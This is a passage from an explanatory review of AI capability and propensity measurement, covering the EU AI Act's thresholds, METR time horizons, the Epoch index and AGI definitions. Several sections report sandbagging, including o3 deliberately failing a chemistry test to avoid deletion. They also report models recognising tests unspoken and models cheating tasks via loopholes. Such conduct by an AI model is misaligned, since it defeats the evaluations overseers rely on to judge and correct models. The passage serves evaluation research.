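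| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |

The type of average hardly matters here because each model has similar levels in all four domains. The method may partly explain this similarity, since an item that demands both logic and abstraction can count towards both. The threshold matters far more, as eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

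Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. By their own figures, however, GPT-4o has a mean of 3.90, so it would fall short, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass. GPT-3.5-Turbo would fall short even of 3.0, although people used it for a very wide variety of tasks. A threshold of 4.0 therefore seems too high for a definition that requires competence, but not excellence, at a wide range of tasks.

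The combined score also mixes competence and generality, which the 2021 study had separated. A model that improves equally in every domain gets a higher score without becoming more even, and a model at level 2 in every domain fails despite its perfect balance. The score suits a law that requires both properties, but regulators shouldn't treat it as a measure of generality alone.

### Compute or behaviour as a legal test

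Compute is the cheaper criterion because a company can estimate it from its own records with a short formula. Running a model on thousands of test items doesn't cost much compared with training a large model, but the expense is significant for small developers. Burden and colleagues would also like to calibrate the levels by testing people. Testers would need about 100,000 participants to confirm directly that one person in 100,000 can solve an item, so the team suggests extrapolating from easier items or recruiting experts.

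Companies can also calculate compute before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. This is especially important for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the kind of capabilities that can create systemic risks, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach that threshold.

Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. The distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scores almost as high as a Llama model 58 times its size. Conversely, a model the size of the smaller Llama in the table would pass 10²³ FLOP after training on 5.6 trillion tokens, yet that Llama scores well below every threshold that Burden and colleagues consider for the law. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute will also produce more capable models.

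Companies could game both criteria. A company could keep its model just below a compute threshold, or train it on a larger model's outputs. A company that wants to avoid legal duties also has a reason to make its model do badly on behavioural tests. The harmonic mean makes this easier, because weakening the model in one domain pulls down the whole score. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing conditions to prevent deliberate underperformance, but they admit that small changes near a threshold are hard to deal with.

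A compute threshold also gives companies more legal certainty, because it doesn't depend on the prompt, the tools or the choice of test items, all of which can change a measured capability. That certainty is limited, because the Commission allows exceptions for models above and below the threshold, based on "significant generality". Someone still has to judge that from what the model does. It would probably be sensible to use compute as a first filter and behavioural tests for disputed cases, which would limit the cost of testing and give the exceptions a clearer basis.

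Modified models raise the same issue. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Much less training than that could still change a model's behaviour considerably. In a companion study, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing capability profiles or individual answers before and after a modification. They also consider indirect signs such as compute, and call for experiments to check how well these reflect changes in behaviour.

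### What the Commission has adopted

The Commission has adopted the compute criterion, not the four-domain test. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that its experts' work informed the guidelines, but the published studies state that they do not represent the Commission's position. The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the law, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

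The European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) says the Commission must amend the 10²⁵ compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and can add benchmarks and other indicators. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which is based on press reports of an internal note, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

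The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. If a company disputes whether its model is general-purpose, the Commission could use these powers to test how general the model is, but it would first have to decide which domains to include and what level is enough.

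## Propensity: what a system tends to do

A system can fail a task that is within its capabilities because of what it tends to do. Suppose a company tells two systems to choose the offer that pays the most on average: $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives $10, $15 and $5, so the second offer is the right choice. Both systems choose the $10. One can't work with probabilities and picks the only offer it can evaluate. The other calculates all three averages correctly but takes the $10 because it strongly avoids risk.

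If the company tells both systems the three averages, the first should choose correctly, while the second will still take the $10. An evaluator who saw only the original answers might wrongly conclude that the second system is weak at quantitative reasoning.

A propensity is a system's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as avoiding risks or agreeing with the user. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo co-authored, proposes a way to measure propensities that builds on the methods for measuring capabilities. The example of the three offers comes from this paper.

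### Too little or too much

In the usual models, having more of a capability never lowers a system's chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues study one such propensity, ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. A system with too much of it makes up answers, and one with too little declines questions it could have answered.

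How strong a propensity can be before it causes errors depends on the item. Suppose a system that tends to choose red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight tendency leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong one does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower and an upper limit on the propensity, between which a system is more likely than not to succeed.

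The midpoint of the band isn't enough to describe an item. A sum such as 15 × 4 has nothing to do with colour, so it allows any colour preference, while the choice between $100 and $101 allows only a very slight preference for red. An item that allowed no preference either way would have a band with the same midpoint as the sum's, 0.

### The two-sided curve

The chance of success on an item is

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

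where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function.

- θ is the system's propensity.
- b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the item's band.
- a′ determines how steeply success falls at the limits. It equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the basic slope and r is half the width of the band.
- A equals 1/σ(a′r)², which makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band.

The first logistic factor is small when the propensity is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. The adjustments to a′ and A keep the chance of success close to 50% at both limits, even for narrow bands.

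The capability model is a special case of the propensity model in which no amount of the propensity is too much, so b_u is infinite. The second factor and A then become 1, a′ becomes a, and the formula reduces to P = σ(a(θ − b_l)). This is the ordinary logistic curve without a guessing parameter, with θ as the capability and b_l as the difficulty.

For the three offers, negative values of θ mean a taste for risk and positive values mean an aversion to it. The band runs from −3 to 1, so r is 2. With a = 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08, which gives these results:

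| Propensity | Chance of choosing the right offer |
|---|---|
| −4 (reckless) | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 (neutral) | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 (very cautious) | 17% |

A reckless system tends to choose the $500, and a very cautious one the certain $10. But the formula gives a mildly risk-seeking system a better chance of success than a neutral one, even though a neutral system by definition chooses the highest average. This is because the curve always peaks in the middle of the band. A curve with a flat top would probably be more realistic.

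### Twelve models under seven instructions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted and answering beyond one's knowledge. Each rubric runs from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to set the limits of each item's band. The team also created 1,412 multiple-choice items that were meant to be easy, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect propensities.

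The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model took the tests with seven system prompts (instructions that come before the user's question), which asked for levels from −3 to +3, and also without any such instruction. Software then found the value of θ that made the observed answers most likely. In a simulation with a true level of −1.5, this method returned −1.51.

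For real models, the measured level usually rose with the level requested in the prompt. The correlation was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Results were weakest for introversion, where only four of the 12 models reached 0.9.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the measured levels match the prompted ones, though. When prompted for +3 on answering beyond one's knowledge, none of the 12 models measured above 1.7. The models may have followed the instruction only partly, or the scale may be off. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what level a prompt really produces.

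The mismatch may be partly due to how the bands end. One item offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The right choice is the $500, however cautious the system is. But GPT-4.1 gave the item a band from −1 to 3, because the rubric stops at 3. With a = 1, the formula then gives an extremely cautious system at level 3 only a 54% chance of success.

Without instructions, some models showed clear preferences. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, for example, favoured red. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also describe o1 as leaning towards introversion, but their estimate of −0.94 has a standard error of 1.96, so it is not evidence of a preference.

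### Do propensities improve forecasts?

To test whether propensities help predict success, the team trained a basic version of the assessor on the 18 demand levels from Zhou and colleagues' capability rubrics. The extended versions also used the items' propensity ratings.

The first test had 360 questions, each with a text, but half of them could not be answered from the text. A system that tends to answer anyway should do badly on that half, and an overly cautious one should do badly on the other. Nine models were tested with prompts that set the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge at three levels (−2, 0 and +2). Adding the ratings for this propensity improved the forecasts in 18 of the 27 cases and raised the average AUROC, calculated from the individual results, from 0.667 to 0.683. The gain is small, but the 18 demand levels already include one for recognising the limits of one's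 knowledge.

The second test used six benchmarks, including law school and university admission tests, that were not designed to measure propensities. Propensities made no clear difference (a gain of 0.0015) when the assessors had trained on items from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of the training, the average gain was 0.019, with gains for ten of the 12 models. Forecasts based on demand levels alone are weakest on new benchmarks, so even a small gain there is useful.

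Replacing each band with its midpoint made the forecasts slightly worse in both tests, which supports the use of two limits. But the assessors learned from the items' ratings, not from the levels of θ measured earlier. To test directly whether a measured propensity transfers to new tasks, evaluators would have to put it into the formula and forecast results on another benchmark.

### A battery of 28 propensities

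In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the approach to 28 propensities, again with Hernández-Orallo as a co-author. They took these from research on people and sorted them into five groups:

- survival: risk aversion and preferring rewards now to rewards later
- needs: intrinsic motivation and the needs for affiliation, achievement and power
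- personality: the "Big Five" traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness
- influence: seven propensities, including cooperativeness, narcissism and answering beyond one's knowledge
- values: ten, including tradition, security and self-direction

The rubrics contain examples for each level. These are some of the examples for risk aversion, where the goal is always the highest average and the risky offer is always the right choice:

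| Certain offer | Risky offer | Average of the risky offer | Upper limit of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% chance of $201 | $100.50 | 0 |
| $100 | 50% chance of $220 | $110 | 1 |
| $100 | 50% chance of $500 | $250 | 2 |
| $950 | 99% chance of $10,000 | $9,900 | 3 |

GPT-4o wrote 8,376 items, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing the bands. Its ratings matched both limits of the intended band in 30.5% of cases and came within one level of both in 83.2%. Romero and colleagues conclude that the ratings stay close to the intended bands.

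These figures give little evidence that GPT-5.1 can tell a mild bias from a strong one. Every intended band starts at −3 and ends at 0, 1 or 2, or is the mirror image of such a band, and the six types are equally common. A rater that recognised only the direction of the bias could answer "−3 to 1" for one direction and "−1 to 3" for the other. It would match a third of the bands exactly and come within one level of all the others.

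The bands also mean that each item detects a bias in only one direction, so evaluators need items for both directions to find a system's level.

Romero and colleagues haven't yet measured any AI system with the battery. They mention the test in which half the questions have no answer in the text, but its result comes from the earlier study. They acknowledge that there are no true bands to compare the ratings with, and that the rubrics will have to be validated by how well they explain and predict behaviour. It is also unclear whether 28 human propensities are the right list for machines. For example, psychologists distinguish the need for power from valuing power, but Romero and colleagues say nobody has shown that this distinction holds for AI systems.

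### Propensities change with the prompt and the settings

Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which indicates an extreme taste for risk. When prompted to have no preference, it scored +1.33, which is fairly cautious. Even a prompt asking for the maximum taste for risk brought it only to −0.27. Either the model's propensity depends heavily on the prompt, or the first score partly reflects something else, such as trouble with the calculations. The second explanation is plausible because the model is small, with 3 billion parameters.

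Switching a model's reasoning on or off can also change how it behaves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved as if all the advice had been sound until 90% of it was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who tested only the default setting would have missed this gradual change, so Kaplan recommends testing both.

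Evaluators can still treat a propensity as a property of a system, even if it changes easily. Measured capabilities also depend on prompts and tools, and evaluators can handle this by attributing them to the whole configuration. They can do the same for propensities and report how much the level varies across prompts. For safety, this range may matter more than the default level, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the prompt.

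### Systems that recognise a test

Test results may also be misleading if a system can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always express it in writing, so evaluators can't rule out this awareness just by reading a model's output.

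Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Kaplan cites research by Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most small effects on their answers in another.

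Where behaviour does change between testing and use, propensity tests are the most likely to mislead, since a model could appear cautious in the test and take risks in use. Capability estimates can also be wrong. For example, a system that could solve most items up to level 5 might deliberately fail everything above level 3. Its characteristic curve would fall sharply after level 3, so it would look like a very regular system of modest capability. An assessor trained on these results would predict further test results very well but would predict performance in real use poorly.

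Such behaviour is called sandbagging, and it has occurred in experiments. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's model o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. The situation was artificial, and Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5. But monitoring can miss deliberate mistakes that look accidental.

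Psychologists can detect people who fake poor results by checking whether they score below chance. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A person who gets five right must therefore know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option gets about 25 right, the same as by guessing, so its score doesn't show that it is underperforming on purpose.

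Evaluators can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, where a system encounters fewer signs of a test. This works for everyday tasks, but ordinary users rarely ask for help with the most dangerous tasks, so the records contain little evidence about the abilities that safety evaluators most need to measure.

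## What fixes the scale: human time, human norms, other models or rubrics

Evaluators have given GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, based on timing people on the same tasks; an index value of 150, based on comparing its benchmark results with other models' results; and an "AGI score" of 57%, based on a list of what a well-educated adult can do. Demand levels come from written rubrics. What evaluators can explain or predict with a number depends on which of these fixes its scale.

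### Human time

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how long the tasks are that an agent can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours.
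2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks METR estimates the length instead.
3. The agent attempts each task several times.
4. Software fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

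The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory (IRT) without guessing, with log₂ h as the capability, log₂ t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. A time horizon is therefore the 50% point of a characteristic curve with human time on the horizontal axis. Because METR times people instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results, an agent's horizon doesn't depend on which other agents took the test.

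An agent with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, and for this agent it is 48 minutes. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. The horizon refers to the time people need, so the agent doesn't necessarily work for four hours.

Hours are easy to understand and form a ratio scale, since an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. But it isn't necessarily twice as difficult. One task may take a day because it has 200 easy steps, and another because it requires an idea that few people would have. Both count as day-long tasks when measuring the time horizon, so the horizon doesn't explain why an agent failed.

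The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor four hours could therefore take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. A company that reads an agent's horizon as its own experienced staff's working time may expect too much of the agent.

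### A horizon of 11 hours or 270

The horizon METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depends on how cheating is counted. In some runs the model passed a task without doing it as intended. The horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not regard either figure as robust.

The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller one, or 4.6 doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 13 months of progress.

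Counting a run in which the model cheats as a success exaggerates its capability, because cheating is not evidence that it could have done the task. But counting every such run as a failure understates its capability if it cheated on tasks it could have done honestly, as Claude apparently did when it looked up fixes in SWE-Bench Pro. METR could repeat those tasks after closing the loopholes to see how many the model can do without cheating.

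A few dozen results can move the horizon this far because METR has so few long tasks. The suite behind *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. A success rate from 31 tasks has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. A value of 270 hours comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the tasks anyone has timed. The published capabilities above level 5 on the demand scales have the same weakness.

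### Other models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI doesn't require anyone to time people. It starts from a large table of benchmark scores, with many gaps because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Software then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. This puts models and benchmarks on one line, where a model scores 50% on a benchmark at its own position.

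As in IRT, only the differences between values matter, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours, questions or skills.

The index is good at tracking progress over several years. Any single benchmark saturates, but the index can continue as long as some models have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones. The highest value rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index can also compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, and estimate a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

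Methods of this kind can also greatly reduce testing. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter that Hernández-Orallo co-writes, describes research that used IRT to forecast benchmark performance with 99.9% of the questions left out, although the forecast is only of an average.

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a new model's results can change an old model's value. For example, if a model scores 60% on benchmark A and 20% on benchmark B, both slopes are 1, and A has a difficulty of 0, then B's difficulty is 1.79 and the model's capability is 0.41. A newer model then scores 90% on A and 50% on B, which alone would put B's difficulty at 2.20. Fitting both models together by least squares on the log odds puts B at 1.99 and raises the old model to 0.51, even though it hasn't answered any more questions.

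The changes can be small. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.3 in one edition of its figures and 142.7 in a later one. Anyone comparing values from different years should still take both from the same edition.

More seriously, you can't use other systems' results to tell a hard test from a broken one. The AI Evaluation Digest describes a tournament between classifiers on a standard collection of datasets. On the "hardest" datasets, a classifier built to get every answer wrong outranked a perfect one, because the apparent difficulty was mostly noise.

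A single line also hides disagreements between tests. Results on Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE broadly agree with the ECI, but results on SuperARC, another test derived from algorithmic information theory, do not. According to the AI Evaluation Digest, leading language models are not getting better at SuperARC, perhaps because the training that improves their step-by-step reasoning makes them worse at compressing information. If Epoch AI had built the ECI mainly from tests like SuperARC, the line might be nearly flat.

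### Human norms

Many people want to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes strong disagreement about how to define AGI, with some people using benchmark results and others using its internal workings or economic impact.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

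| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

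The abilities divide into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each worth 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks that belong to each ability instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand and add the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors who choose different questions could give the same system different scores.

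The profile is more informative than the total. Both models score 0% for storing new long-term memories, which helps explain why an assistant may need the same instructions again in every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their measure does not directly predict automation, because it covers basic mental abilities rather than the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

### Equal weights and single tests

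Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a zero for memory storage should matter more than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything cannot build on experience. He proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability is related to the general factor g in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on.

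Reynolds's illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, with memory storage at 7%, less than in the original. Applied to the published results, they raise the totals of the systems whose lack of memory prompted the objection, GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and recommends reporting both totals, but no plausible set of weights would let readers tell from an average that one ability is missing.

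*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging itself and proposes "coherent sufficiency", which requires balance between abilities instead of letting strengths make up for gaps. Replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric one would go too far, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0%, which would hide all the progress between them.

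Reynolds also wants evaluators to repeat the tests. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, a single test can't show which figure to trust. One of his remedies is a profile stability index. An evaluator changes the conditions, for example by adding a delay or removing a search tool, and correlates the ten new scores with the old ones. The index is (1 + r)/2, where r is the average correlation. It detects a change in the shape of the profile but not a general decline, because if every score fell by half, r and the index would both be 1. He therefore adds separate measures of whether a system retains what it has learned and whether it corrects its mistakes.

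### Percentiles of a human sample

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), compares a system directly with people and lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier defined universal intelligence with Hutter without reference to people.

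The evaluation has three stages:

1. The system takes a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, which an independent party has checked.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. The evaluators calculate the share of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the team is still working with academics on the tests. It found large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

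Percentiles give each score a clear meaning, but combining them can be misleading. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the scores were normally distributed and every two faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be. A system above all ten medians would have more even strengths than most people in the sample.

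Percentiles also stop registering improvement once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. Measuring precisely near the top takes a large, expensive sample, since even among 1,000 people only ten are above the 99th percentile. Some current benchmarks use far fewer people. The AI Evaluation Digest describes a spatial reasoning benchmark whose human baseline comes from 16 participants, so each person makes up more than 6% of the sample.

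### Which humans, and which abilities?

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and their skills suit the tasks they have grown up with. DeepMind's framework partly addresses this by specifying the sample and the conditions. That makes the reference point clear, but it is still a convention. The same system would rank at a lower percentile on many tasks if it were compared with a sample of university graduates.

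A list of human abilities may also be the wrong list for machines. Zhou and colleagues regard reasoning and comprehension as meaningful for both, but consider working memory and processing speed not very insightful for AI. Burnell and colleagues note that speed, for example, depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they measure it separately and leave it out of the ten faculties. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed 10% of the total score. GPT-5 gets 3% out of that 10%, so faster computers could in principle add up to seven points to its score without any change to the model.

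*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the CHC approach with using a theory that was not developed to judge AI. But it points out that evaluators still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the results, and that a standard procedure for people does not make a test valid for machines. Personality questionnaires are an extreme case. The AI Evaluation Digest describes research in which 81 to 90% of the apparent personality of leading models came from a bias towards one end of the answer scale, compared with 9 to 16% in people.

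### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is

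generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training examples don't already supply. Prior knowledge is what the system had at the start that helps with the task, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning.

For example, suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. A test of skill gives them the same score, but if they began with the same knowledge, the first learned far more efficiently. If a programmer had built a winning strategy into the first program, the comparison would change, because that strategy counts as prior knowledge.

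Chollet defines these quantities with algorithmic information theory, so evaluators can't calculate them exactly, for the same reason they can't calculate Kolmogorov complexity. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is simpler. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge.

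An ordinary ARC score is the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't account for a system's prior knowledge or how many similar puzzles it saw in training, so a developer can still raise the score by training on more of them. The AI Evaluation Digest notes that SuperARC's items come from algorithmic information theory, unlike those of the original ARC. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, comes closer to Chollet's idea because it also compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. But the prior knowledge of commercial models remains unknown because their developers rarely publish the training data.

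Learning efficiency matters most for work that no training data covers. It may matter very little for familiar work. A hospital that needs scans read correctly, for example, has no reason to care how many scans the system learned from.

### Written rubrics

The advantage of demand levels is clearest after a failure. Suppose an agent fails a programming task that takes people eight hours. Its time horizon shows only that it often fails tasks of this length, and its ECI value doesn't refer to the task. If an evaluator has rated the task and measured the agent's capability profile, the results may show that the task requires level 5 knowledge of an applied science and the agent is at level 3. The company can then give the agent the missing information or call in an expert.

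Unlike ECI values, demand levels and capability profiles stay the same when evaluators add a new model. But the rubrics still depend on the other reference points, because the volume scale uses human time, the general rule for levels uses the share of people who could solve an item, and a language model applies the instructions.

The rubrics are weakest on long, practical work, which the rated items hardly cover. Zhou and colleagues think researchers must solve the problems of benchmark-based evaluation before moving on to interactive and adaptive tests. That order is reasonable for research, but companies are already using agents for long, practical work.

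Agents' Last Exam, which the AI Evaluation Digest describes, is an example of such a test. It has 1,490 tasks from experts in 55 fields of computer-based work, and software grades the results. The best agents pass about a quarter of the tasks and almost none of the hardest. Most failures come from a weak understanding of the field rather than mistakes in carrying out the steps. If that holds more widely, the knowledge scales might explain many failures that task length does not.

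Evaluators could test this by rating METR's tasks with the rubrics, then comparing forecasts based on human time, on the demand levels and on both. If adding human time to the demand levels improved the forecasts, long tasks would require something that the scales lack, perhaps keeping track of a goal or recovering from mistakes. If it didn't, task length would mostly be a stand-in for demands that the rubrics already cover.

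| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it explains | What it predicts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (METR) | The time skilled people take | Little, since length mixes many demands | Success on similar tasks of a given length | Few long tasks; depends on who is timed and how cheating counts |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Results of other models on shared benchmarks | Little, since all skills share one line | Trends and average scores on other benchmarks | Old values move; broken tests can look hard |
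| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Abilities of a well-educated adult | Which human abilities are missing | Not designed to predict automation | Arbitrary weights; the total hides gaps |
| Cognitive profile (Burnell and colleagues) | Scores of a human sample | Strengths and weaknesses relative to people | Possible trouble in real tasks, still untested | Expensive samples; percentiles run out at the top |
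| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Prior knowledge and experience | Whether skill comes from learning ability or from preparation | In principle, how quickly a system masters new tasks | Nobody can measure its terms exactly; ARC scores only approximate it |
| Demand levels (Zhou and colleagues) | Written descriptions of each level | Which demand exceeds which capability | Success on single questions, less well on new benchmarks | Depends on the annotator; few very hard, long or practical tasks |
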